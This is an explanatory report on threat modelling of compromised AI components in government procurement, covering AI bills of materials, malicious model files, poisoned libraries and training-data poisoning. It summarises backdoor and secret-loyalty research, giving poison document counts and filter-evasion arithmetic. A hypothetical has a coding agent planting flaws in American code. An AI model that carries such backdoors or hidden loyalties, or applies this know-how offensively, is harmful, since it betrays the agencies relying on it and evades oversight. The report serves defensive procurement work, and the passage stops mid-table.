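# Threat modelling of compromised AI components in government procurement

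## What a compromised AI component is and how agencies come to buy one

A government agency that buys an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually buys the work of several organisations. One company trained the model, others supplied data and software libraries, another rents out the computers, and a contractor may have put the parts together. The model, data, libraries and computers are all AI components. A component is compromised if someone has secretly altered it to serve their own purpose or to fail the buyer. Threat modelling means working out in advance who might do that, how, and with what effect, and what the buyer will do about it. The written result is called a threat model.

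*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical case set in late 2028. Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of engineers at a leading AI company and work out how the company filters its training data. They then flood public code repositories with material that will pass the filter. The company's next coding agent, a model that writes software largely on its own, learns from that material. It behaves normally for most customers. When it recognises signs of an American codebase, such as the naming habits of federal contractors, it adds subtle security flaws, but rarely enough that the rate looks ordinary. Government agencies and defence contractors are using the agent within weeks. The company takes nine months to find out, and by then nobody can tell which code is compromised.

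Nothing on that scale is publicly known to have happened, but a much cruder version has. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on, and users could then bypass its safeguards. In the hypothetical case, the agencies did nothing obviously careless. They bought a popular product from a reputable supplier that was also a victim.

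### What tampering changes in a model

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what output it gives for any input. In training, a program repeatedly runs huge quantities of text through the model, measures how far its predictions are from the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. An agency's contractor might use it to make a general model summarise benefit claims in the agency's format. Anyone who can influence the examples at either stage can influence the weights, and adding chosen material to the data for that purpose is called data poisoning.

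The attacker damages the system's integrity, which in information security means its freedom from secret or unauthorised changes. Integrity is distinct from confidentiality, which means that secrets stay secret, and availability, which means that the system runs when people need it. Stealing a copy of the weights, for example, breaches confidentiality. In the hypothetical case the weights never leaked and the service never went down, so the coding agent would have passed a review that covered only leaks and outages.

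Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets less attention than availability or confidentiality. Outages cost suppliers money immediately, so suppliers have a commercial reason to maintain availability, and confidentiality at least has a defensive framework from the research organisation RAND. They grant that suppliers also have an incentive to protect their reputations from the harm a compromised model could do. That incentive is weaker than it looks, because tampering damages a reputation only after someone discovers it, and the attacker has designed it to avoid detection.

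Some compromised models work badly, which ordinary performance tests tend to pick up. A backdoor is harder to find because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, which can be a word, a pattern or a circumstance. The coding agent has a backdoor, and its trigger is code that looks American. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance some party's interests across many situations, and it needs no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that backdoors were already feasible, but that the models of the time could not scheme for an attacker as a sophisticated secret loyalty would require. They expected models to gain this ability in the near future, so an agency signing a five-year contract should not rely on its absence.

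Agencies have decades of experience dealing with tampering in ordinary software, but much of it does not carry over to AI models. Programmers write software as explicit instructions, so an investigator can look for a malicious change by comparing the suspect version line by line with an older one. A model learns its behaviour from examples, and poisoned examples shift its weights by the same process as clean ones, so an investigator cannot find the tampering by reading code.

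Agencies seldom read the source code of the commercial software they buy, and some tampering with a model's weights can be detected. Banerjee and Aarne point out that zeroing some weights or adding random noise shows up in a comparison with the developer's saved copies. If someone swaps one weights file for another, a checksum (a short fingerprint that software computes from a file) will expose the swap. But a matching checksum establishes only that the agency received the file the developer released. If the model was poisoned during training, the developer unknowingly releases the poisoned file and the checksum still matches. Someone with the source code and enough time can in principle find a malicious instruction in software, but even the developer may fail to find the poisoning in a model, since both testing and direct examination of weights have serious limits.

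### Three ways an agency gets a model

How much an agency can check depends first on how the model arrives.

Agencies often buy an AI component as a service that staff reach over a network, while the supplier keeps the weights. The Defense Department's GenAI.mil portal is the largest federal example. The department opened it in December 2025 to give staff access to commercial tools, and in August 2026 added Grok and ChatGPT alongside Google's Gemini (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Civilian agencies buy the same kind of service. A series of 2025 agreements let agencies buy AI tools from tech companies at a discount (Dudley, 2026, *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*).

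With a service, the agency can inspect what its staff type in, what comes back, and any documents the supplier chooses to share. Testers call this black-box access. The agency cannot examine the weights or the training data. Unless the contract forbids it, the supplier can also replace the model at any time and keep the same product name.

A model can also come inside a commercial product that the agency bought for some other reason. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* describes new agency lists of commercial AI that include features built into Adobe programs and iPhones. Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) finds that states acquire AI partly by renewing broader technology contracts that now include AI features. In such cases, perhaps no official ever decided to buy AI. The agency can inspect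 even less than with a plain service, because testers can reach the model only through the product's own software, and the vendor may not have told the agency whose model it is.

Federal reporting rules make these products even harder to see. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, requires a yearly inventory of AI uses. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies may report twenty common uses collectively instead of individually, unless a use counts as high-impact. This avoids needless paperwork for uses such as transcribing meetings and booking travel. But the twenty also include managing security controls and generating code, which the coding agent in the hypothetical case does.

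The remaining route is to buy from an integrator, a contractor that assembles components from several suppliers and sells the result to the agency. The integrator takes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, fine-tunes it for the agency's task and installs it, perhaps on the agency's own computers. If the contract gives the agency the model files, this route allows the most inspection. Testers can run the model as often as they like on inputs the supplier never sees, and they can study the weights directly (white-box access). They can also check the original download against the developer's checksum.

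They cannot do the same for the finished product, because fine-tuning legitimately changes the weights, and the fingerprint no longer matches the original whether or not the integrator was honest. The original developer may also never have published its training data or code. The integrator is also one more party that could tamper with the model. Contractors of some kind are usually involved. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found them in 72% of fully deployed federal uses, among the minority of inventory entries that give any detail on who developed the system.

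### Who decides what

Five officials or offices shape a typical purchase.

| Official | What they decide |
| --- | --- |
| Programme manager | What the system must do, and therefore which properties the requirements cover |
| Contracting officer | Which offer wins and on what terms; this official signs for the government |
| Chief AI officer | Whether the use complies with AI policy, and whether to waive a required safeguard |
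| Authorising official | Whether to accept the system's security risk and permit its use |
| Budget office | How much money the agency requests, and for which activities |

None of these jobs usually includes checking whether someone has tampered with the model, and each official can reasonably assume that another is doing it. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) calls for collaboration across functions in AI purchases, but this helps only if someone raises the possibility of tampering.

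According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, chief AI officers must both ensure compliance and champion their agency's AI strategy, which is an awkward combination. They may also waive minimum safeguards for a high-impact use, meaning one where the AI's output is a principal basis for a consequential decision. OMB requires the officer to determine in writing that the safeguard would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and to report the waiver within 30 days. Formal waivers may be a smaller problem than missing information, since Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing risk.

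The authorising official decides whether to grant an authorisation to operate after a security assessment at a single point in time. Brookings notes that major changes typically trigger a new assessment. Critics of the process told the White House that it struggles to keep pace with AI. When a supplier updates its model every few weeks, the official must judge which updates count as major, often without seeing what changed. The budget office has to plan further ahead, because federal budgeting starts about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. Planning to fund checks in October 2028 therefore starts around April 2027, quite possibly before the model exists.

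### How much AI the federal government uses

OMB's inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 56 agencies and a rise of 105% from 1,757 uses the year before, while Brookings counts 41 agencies and a rise of 69%. The growth rates differ because the 2024 totals differ, with Brookings' percentages implying roughly 2,130 uses that year. Even the lower rate overstates the growth in actual use. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the cause was more comprehensive reporting, with no major change in actual use. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that 1,818 uses, about half of the total, had reached a pilot or full deployment.

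The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers 1,743 new federal AI contracts from September 2023 to March 2026. The government had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, but they could eventually be worth $91.8 billion, and Defense accounted for 98.9% of that potential value. Denford and colleagues found the contracts by searching descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so the count usually misses routine software renewals that happen to include a model.

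Some figures still in circulation are out of date. Banerjee and Aarne cite a rise in the value of Defense AI contracts from $269 million to $4.3 billion between August 2022 and August 2023. The equivalent figure in the newer data is $90.7 billion, about 21 times the $4.3 billion, though it covers a longer period.

Use inside the department has grown just as abruptly. Early in 2025, roughly 80,000 people there used generative AI. In September 2026, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day, Harper reported. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same week, which is hard to reconcile with Mazol's. By either figure, a single compromised model behind the portal could reach more people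 than most agencies employ.

### The four questions

Most threat modelling methods come down to four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do it well? The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, sets them out in nearly those words. In an earlier book by one of the fifteen, Adam Shostack, the first question was "What are you building?" (the book's introduction appears in Packt's *How To Use This Book*). The Manifesto and Shostack's *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) both use "What are we working on?", which suits a procurement office better because it builds very little itself.

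To identify what can go wrong, an agency buying AI goes through the components one at a time, works out how someone could have altered each, and judges which alterations would do the most harm. It then has a few possible responses: refuse a supplier, add a contract term, pay for a test, restrict what the system may access, or accept the risk openly. The agency has to reassess how well it did this whenever the supplier changes the model, in keeping with the Manifesto's preference for continuous refinement over a single delivery.

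All of this depends on answering the opening question, which for a purchase means listing the components and the organisations behind them. Federal agencies start with a list that has little detail. The inventory form OMB has them fill in has fields for the vendor's name and the training data, but not for the name of the underlying model.

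## Listing the components and their suppliers

To look for tampering, an agency needs a fuller list of components than the federal inventory requires. For each component, the agency needs to know who supplied it, where the supplier got it, who can change it after delivery, and where control of it passed from one organisation to another.

Suppose an agency buys a system that summarises benefit claims. An integrator built it from an open-weight model and installed it on the agency's computers. The contract names only the integrator, but several other parties contributed to the system. A developer trained the original model, a public website distributed it, and a subcontractor wrote the fine-tuning examples. Volunteers maintain the software libraries, and another company runs a search service that the system uses.

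*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies in seven other countries, covers data, models, software, infrastructure and outside services. The agencies recommend identifying manufacturers, distributors and subcontractors as well as direct suppliers. They also note that ownership may change, so an entry in the list that was accurate when the contract was signed can later be wrong.

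The agency next marks each handover. In the benefits example, the developer publishes the weights, the integrator downloads them, the subcontractor sends its examples to the integrator, and the integrator installs the result. Threat modellers call each handover a trust boundary because the recipient has to rely on what someone else did before it. For each one, the agency records what the previous holder could have altered and what evidence arrived with the component. Evidence from one handover is of little use for checking earlier ones. NCSC-NZ notes, for example, that a matching checksum does not detect changes made before publication.

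Procurement records describe what arrived, so later changes are easy to miss. The integrator's support staff may be able to install new weights remotely. The library maintainers release updates that the system may install automatically, and the search company can change its results without touching the agency's computers. It helps to ask who holds the credentials for each kind of update and whether anyone at the agency must approve it before it takes effect.

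### The AI bill of materials

A supplier can provide much of this information as an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the models, datasets, software and suppliers in an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components of a program. Companies already exchange SBOMs in two common machine-readable formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. An agency with hundreds of systems needs such a format because it cannot search PDF files by hand on the day someone reports an unsafe library.

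In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published fifty minimum elements for these lists, grouped into seven clusters. Its members include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in the other G7 countries. The group wrote the elements for cybersecurity in general, but each cluster helps answer a question about tampering.

| Cluster | What it records | Tampering question it helps answer |
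| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata (10 elements) | Who wrote the list, when, with what tool and at what stage of development, plus the author's digital signature | Is the list current, and has anyone altered it since the author signed it? |
| System-level properties (9) | The system's components, producer and version, how data moves between components, and which outside services it uses | Through which connections could an outsider influence the system? |
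| Models (13) | Each model's name, version, producers, checksum and training methods, and the models it derives from | Which organisations have had a hand in the weights? |
| Dataset properties (10) | Where the data came from and how people collected, cleaned and labelled it | Who had a chance to plant material in the training data? |
| Infrastructure (2) | Libraries, frameworks and firmware, with a link to a hardware list if one exists | Does the system depend on software or hardware with a reported compromise? |
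| Security properties (4) | Protective controls, certifications and links to known vulnerabilities | What does the supplier say it does to prevent tampering? |
| Key performance indicators (2) | Security measurements such as robustness, and operating figures such as uptime | What is normal for this system, so that a later change stands out? |

The model and dataset clusters add the most to an ordinary software list. The model entry can name several producers, including whoever fine-tuned the model, and the dataset entry covers the tools used for labelling and filtering. Performance figures are much less useful against a backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared.

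An agency has to add two missing elements to the list itself. The first is how much a system can decide or do on its own, because a compromised model that can alter payment records is a different problem from one that drafts text for a clerk to read. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered this element and recognised that it could help in judging the damage from a compromise, but left it out. The second is who can change a component after delivery. The list has no element for this, although a supplier may describe its access controls under security properties.

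In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) offer friendly criticism of the G7 list. Allan Friedman led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The memo's main complaint is that a "minimum" nobody has to meet cannot serve as a baseline. Some elements, such as security controls, are also so open-ended that two suppliers could fill them in quite differently. Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting from 21 fields about models and datasets, on top of a full SBOM.

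### The general list for software

The software part of the list has its own minimum elements. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partner organisations, updated them in July, replacing a 2021 version. The elements are 17 data fields, eight about each component and nine about the list itself, and rules on how to keep the list. They apply to all software, including AI systems, but include nothing specific to AI. The G7 elements are meant to supplement them, so an agency needs both.

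The general list is the better of the two for ordinary libraries. It should include every component, down to the libraries that other libraries depend on, and the supplier should issue a new list with every release. It fits models less well. Suppliers may leave out files that are not code, which arguably include weights and datasets. Each component also has only one named producer, so a fine-tuned model could appear under the integrator's name alone.

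For an agency worried about tampering, the most useful rule is that suppliers should say whether any missing required information is unknown to them or withheld. The agency may be able to get withheld information under a confidentiality agreement. If the supplier doesn't know the information, it cannot vouch for that part of the component's history. CISA adds that a buyer may treat a list as incomplete if the supplier withholds essential component data.

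Online services, such as the large federal AI portals, are harder to cover. CISA acknowledges that they change so often that issuing a new list each time might overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. It leaves the question of how often suppliers should issue lists for future work.

### A sample entry

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) provides the best evidence on which fields suppliers leave blank. Erfan and colleagues studied models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a large public website for sharing models. They used an automatic tool to turn each model's public page into a bill of materials, producing 97,940 in total.

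The entry below is for the benefits system and uses invented names. Most of its fields come from Friedman and Leiserson. The right-hand column gives the share of lists in which Erfan and colleagues found the equivalent field blank.

| Field | Sample entry | Blank in public lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model name and version | ClaimSummary 1.3 | 0% |
| Model supplier | Integrator A | Under 0.1% |
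| Model origin and lineage | Fine-tuned from B-Base 2, released by Developer B | No figure |
| Integrity reference | One checksum for the original download, another for the fine-tuned weights | No figure |
| Licence | Developer B's open licence | 27% |
| Datasets | Fine-tuning: 40,000 past claims with summaries written by Subcontractor C. Original training: withheld by Developer B | 61% |
| Data processing history | Original training: unknown to Integrator A | No figure |
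| Known limitations | Unreliable on handwritten forms | 83% |
| Safety-risk assessment | Blank | 90% |
| Who can change it after delivery (added by the agency) | Integrator A's support staff, remotely, without agency approval | No figure |

A completed field may still contain no useful information. Nearly every list had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text. An official who checked only for empty fields would accept almost all of these descriptions.

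The tool may have caused some of the gaps. Several fields, including intended use and information about training, were blank in every list. It is hard to believe that none of the tens of thousands of publishers stated what their model was for, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in what the tool extracts may affect the results. The figures also describe public web pages, not lists that a contractor prepared for a paying customer. They are a fair guide to what an integrator can learn about an open-weight model without contacting anyone.

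Some models are better documented than others. Among models whose pages cited a research paper, 65% also named a dataset, compared with 35% of the rest. An agency or integrator choosing between two otherwise similar models could reasonably prefer the better documented one. It would be easier to investigate, though the documentation wouldn't make poisoned data any less likely.

### Why suppliers do or do not produce these lists

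The US Army floated the idea of getting AI bills of materials from its contractors in 2023, but dropped it in April 2024 amid an industry outcry, as Breaking Defense reported. It decided to ask for a much less detailed "summary card" instead. Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, compared the card to a baseball card and said it was less threatening to companies' intellectual property, according to C4ISRNET's *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (2024).

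The companies had a point. While the Army was still considering the full list, Bang conceded that someone might be able to work backwards to a vendor's algorithm, depending on what the Army requested, according to the defence technology association AFCEA. The Commerce Department made a similar concession in its rule on Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says the department first proposed that companies file bills of materials. After comments about how sensitive the information was, it settled for supporting records that companies would hand over on request.

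Friedman and Leiserson also describe secrecy as an obstacle. Many of the largest developers treat their training data and the ancestry of their models as trade secrets, so the most widely used models often have no provenance (the record of where a component came from and who changed it). Some suppliers cannot provide this record even if they want to, because someone else cleaned and filtered the data before they received it.

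Another obstacle is that nobody has settled what the list should contain. A supplier that builds one today may find that its next customer wants different fields in a different layout, or that it has paid to collect information that does little to manage risk. Waiting therefore makes commercial sense, and each supplier that waits makes it easier for others to do the same.

Suppliers also have reasons to list their components. A company that knows what is in its products can easily answer customers' questions and quickly tell whether a newly reported problem affects it. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AI bills of materials internally already, possibly because they expect the government to require them.

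Federal policy moved the other way in January 2026, when OMB withdrew its memos telling agencies to collect security attestations and, where appropriate, SBOMs from software suppliers. According to Morgan Lewis, agencies now decide what to ask for based on their own view of the risk. US law still requires an SBOM from makers of medical devices that fall under its cybersecurity provisions.

Friedman and Leiserson would phase in a requirement. Suppliers would first have to keep an inventory and use it to answer questions, while a working group of developers, integrators, agencies and others agreed on the contents of a standard list. Agencies would demand the list itself only after that. Friedman and Leiserson admit that in the first stage the buyer has to take the supplier's word that the inventory exists and is adequate, although the law on false claims offers some protection.

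A proposal in Congress would skip the first stage. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026) would change the annual defence bill to stop the Defense Department from awarding, renewing or extending a contract that uses AI unless the contractor had submitted a bill of materials. The contractor would have to deliver an updated one within 48 hours of a request. The amendment includes 20 of the memo's 21 fields, omitting only the supporting documentation for models. It also covers what AI agents can read, write and execute, and who modified each component, when and why, which would fill both gaps in the G7 list. But it fixes the contents before the industry has agreed on them. Friedman and Leiserson expect suppliers to fight a requirement that arrives in that order, and the Army's experience suggests they are right.

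### What a list can do about a compromised component

Even a complete and accurate list can describe a poisoned model. In the hypothetical coding agent case, the AI company could truthfully have listed public code repositories among its training data and supplied a correct checksum for the poisoned weights.

A dishonest supplier can easily falsify the list, because it fills in the list itself. A digital signature identifies the author and shows that nobody has altered the list since it was signed, but the author can sign a false list. CISA's minimum elements do not include checks of accuracy and completeness, though CISA suggests analysing the delivered program for software that the list omits. This analysis can find an unlisted library but not an unlisted dataset, because a dataset leaves no separate file in the finished model.

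Friedman and Leiserson largely accept this. They write that the lists do little by themselves for a customer's security and cannot capture what a system is doing at a given moment, especially when it connects to outside tools as it runs. They support the lists because customers can respond faster once someone discovers that a component is bad.

Suppose researchers announce that B-Base 2 contains a backdoor. An agency with good lists can search them for the name, find the benefits system and disconnect it the same day. The integrator sells the model as ClaimSummary, so the agency needs the lineage field to find it under B-Base 2. An agency without lists has to write to every vendor and wait. CISA likewise expects organisations with SBOMs to respond significantly faster than those without, though neither source quantifies the time saved. The argument still seems sound, because searching an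 existing list is bound to be quicker than compiling one during an emergency.

The time saved depends on the fields being filled in. If the compromised component were a public dataset, a search could find it only in the 39% of lists that name any dataset. The rest would return no match, which an official might easily take to mean that the system is unaffected. An entry marked "unknown" or "withheld" should therefore count as possibly affected until the supplier shows otherwise.

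The agency could use its lists to find out which teams had bought a product containing the coding agent. But a bill of materials for a finished program covers the parts inside it, not the tool that wrote the code. To trace nine months of suspect code, the agency would also need its own record of what the agent had written.

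## How models and their surrounding software are compromised

Some attacks on AI components change files or software, so that a computer runs code or loads weights the buyer never chose. Others change what the model learns in training. Security staff already have tools for most malicious files, but no virus scanner can predict a model's behaviour from its weights.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Effect | Evidence so far |
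| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious code in a saved model file | A place to upload a file that others download | The code runs on any computer that loads the model | Attackers have done it |
| Impersonated or taken-over account or web address | A lookalike name, a stolen password or a lapsed registration | The buyer gets the attacker's file from a trusted name | Experiments |
| Poisoned software library | The ability to publish or change a package that the system installs | The attacker's code runs inside the system | A familiar attack on ordinary software |
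| Replaced weights | Permission to write to the computers that store or run the model | Any behaviour the attacker has trained in | A warning from researchers |
| Degraded performance | Influence over training data, or access to the weights | Poor work, either in general or on chosen inputs | Experiments |
| Systematic bias | Influence over training data | A consistent tilt towards one side | Experiments |
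| Backdoor | Influence over training data, or access to the weights | Hidden behaviour when the trigger appears | Experiments, plus one doubtful claim from the wild |
| Secret loyalty | Control over part of the training | The model advances some party's interests | Narrow versions in experiments; broad ones are a forecast |

One attack can combine several routes, as the hypothetical coding agent case did with stolen credentials and poisoned public code.

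### Altered files and software

A model file is mostly numbers, but some file formats can also hold instructions. The best known is pickle, which the programming language Python uses to save objects. When someone loads a pickle file, Python may run code hidden inside it, before anyone has used the model. The attacker doesn't need to know how to train a model. The code has the permissions of whoever loaded the file, so it can copy passwords, delete records or let the attacker back in later.

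*Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that attackers have put such files on public model repositories. It also cites Sleepy Pickle, a demonstration by researchers. A safer format, safetensors, stores a model's weights without runnable code, which closes this route but does not protect against weights that were poisoned before being saved. In the benefits system, the first computer at risk belongs to Integrator A, which downloads B-Base 2 and loads it for fine-tuning. An intruder on that computer could then alter ClaimSummary.

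An attacker who cannot change the genuine file can offer a fake under a similar name, or take over an account or web address that people already trust. This takes little effort for some datasets, which are distributed as lists of web addresses whose contents each user downloads afresh. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy lapsed addresses on such a list. The attacker then chooses what those addresses supply. An attacker who took over a developer's repository account could similarly replace a file and publish a matching checksum beside the altered version.

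Software libraries install other libraries, so a system may depend on code written by people nobody at the agency has heard of. An attacker can slip code into a genuine library, or publish a fake one under a name that leads the installer to fetch it instead of the real one. The code could then change a claim summary after the model has written it, and a checksum of the model's weights would not reveal the change. AI coding tools may give attackers another way in. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks warned that a programmer's AI assistant could fetch a malicious package that an attacker had planted online. He was describing a possibility rather than an attack he had seen.

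The attacker can also train a compromised version of the model elsewhere and copy it over the genuine weights. This requires write access to the computers that store or run the model, which an intruder could get by stealing an administrator's password. In the benefits system, Integrator A's support staff already have this access. Users might not notice the replacement. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained hidden behaviour into copies of an open-weight model, and the altered copies were almost indistinguishable from the originals in ordinary conversations.

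A checksum exposes such a swap only if someone compares it with the file that is running, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the comparison periodically while the model is in use. They also point out that an attacker could leave the weights alone and replace the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator usually gives a model. The replacement could put a backdoor's trigger into every conversation.

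### Degraded performance and systematic bias

Most attacks on learned behaviour poison the training data, and the access an attacker needs depends on the stage of training. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, uses text from across the public web, so an outsider can contribute to it by publishing something online. Post-training then uses smaller, mostly private sets of examples to turn the resulting model into a useful assistant. To poison those, an attacker usually needs an insider, a contractor who writes the examples, or a way to manipulate the ratings that users give a model's answers.

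An attacker's simplest aim is to make the model worse, which Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage. They think it unlikely until AI matters more to weapons programmes and critical infrastructure. Making a model fail on chosen inputs seems more useful to an attacker than making it fail in general. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* cites a study in which researchers manipulated an AI malware detector into labelling malicious files as harmless. A detector that failed only on one attacker's files could still score well on average, because those files would be a tiny part of any test.

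Bias is a consistent tilt in a model's output. Graf and colleagues tested whether comments on web pages could cause it. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on web text containing a little poison that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then checked which of two matching statements each model rated as more likely. With 0.1% poison, the largest model rated the attacker's preferred statement as more likely 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model.

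Most of this effect disappeared when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean examples. The largest model's score fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for its clean counterpart. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but less than 15% in the two largest. If that pattern holds in larger models, planting a lasting preference through web comments would be hard.

Banerjee and Aarne consider bias the least worrying way to make a model serve an attacker's purposes, because testers can find it by repeatedly asking the model about the affected subject. This works for political bias, which is an obvious thing to test for, but less well for a slight preference between two aircraft suppliers, which testers may not think to check.

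### Backdoors

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, did more than any other research to draw attention to backdoors in language models. They trained backdoors into models, including one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived the kind of safety training that developers use to remove bad behaviour. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, training against the bad behaviour could even hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

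Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the fine-tuning, so their result applies most directly to a dishonest integrator or an insider. They did not show that an outsider could plant a backdoor, or that backdoors are impossible to find. Later researchers detected these sleeper agents with simple probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Lamerton and Roger note that nobody yet knows whether probes would work on models trained to resist them.

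Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an outsider would need hardly depends on how much text a model is trained on. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker would poison a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount for a large model.

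The behaviour Souly and colleagues implanted made the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. They chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining. It would be a nuisance in the benefits system, but a clerk would notice it the first time it happened. An attacker who wants stolen data or subtly flawed code needs the model to do something harder. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this objection, and adds that even the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

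Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives post-training, which every commercial model goes through. In a separate experiment, they gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually removed it.

Their fine-tuning results are more relevant to a contractor's work. They fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Subcontractor C wrote summaries for 40,000 past claims, and an agency should not assume that the honest summaries would dilute a few bad ones. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which only 32 poisoned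 examples put a backdoor into a safety classifier, the kind of component that an agency might buy to monitor another model.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text can plant a harmful action and whether the backdoor survives post-training, two of the questions that Souly and colleagues had left open. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that types commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from an address that the attacker controls, so the attacker could change the script at any time without altering the model again.

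One trigger was a file path containing a company's name. A user at that company could set off the backdoor with an ordinary request, with no further action by the attacker. Hu and colleagues counted a test prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the malicious command, reasoning that a working agent would meet the trigger many times. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the finished 4-billion-parameter agent, 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of general ability.

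That dose is large, at around 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues tried smaller doses only with a different trigger, an odd string of characters that the attacker has to put in front of the agent. With that trigger, the full dose worked on 20% of prompts and 2,500 documents worked on 1.4%. Souly and colleagues had reliably produced gibberish with 250 longer documents, which held 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The 2,500 documents held slightly more, about 500,000 tokens, but rarely produced a working attack on an agent. The exact rate of 1.4% is unreliable, since this was a single run and 20 times as many documents gave only 0.8%.

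Model size also had opposite effects in the two 2026 experiments. Larger models kept more of Hu's backdoor through post-training but less of Graf's bias. Perhaps fine-tuning on ordinary conversations weakens a preference that affects those conversations but not a response to a trigger that never appears in them, though neither experiment tests this explanation. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they are extrapolating from 4 billion parameters to models at least hundreds of times larger. They also leave open whether poisoned pretraining text could make an agent write subtle flaws suited to each program it edits, as the coding agent in the hypothetical case does.

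### How much poison gets past a filter

Developers filter their training text, so an outsider has to publish more poisoned text than the attack requires. To estimate how much more, Banerjee and Aarne start with Souly's 250 documents and assume 1,150 tokens in each, or about 287,000 tokens in total. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker must plant a thousand times as much, or about 287 million tokens.

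Banerjee and Aarne compare the attacker's 287 million tokens with the training text of a very large model. They assume the model has 5 trillion parameters and, by a common rule of thumb, 20 tokens of training text for each, or 100 trillion tokens in total. The attacker's tokens would make up 0.00029% of the text. They conclude that even an extraordinarily accurate filter would let through enough poison to compromise a model.

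The multiplication is right, but the answer depends heavily on what goes into it. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Documents to plant | Tokens to plant | Compared with the training text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banerjee and Aarne's original | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |
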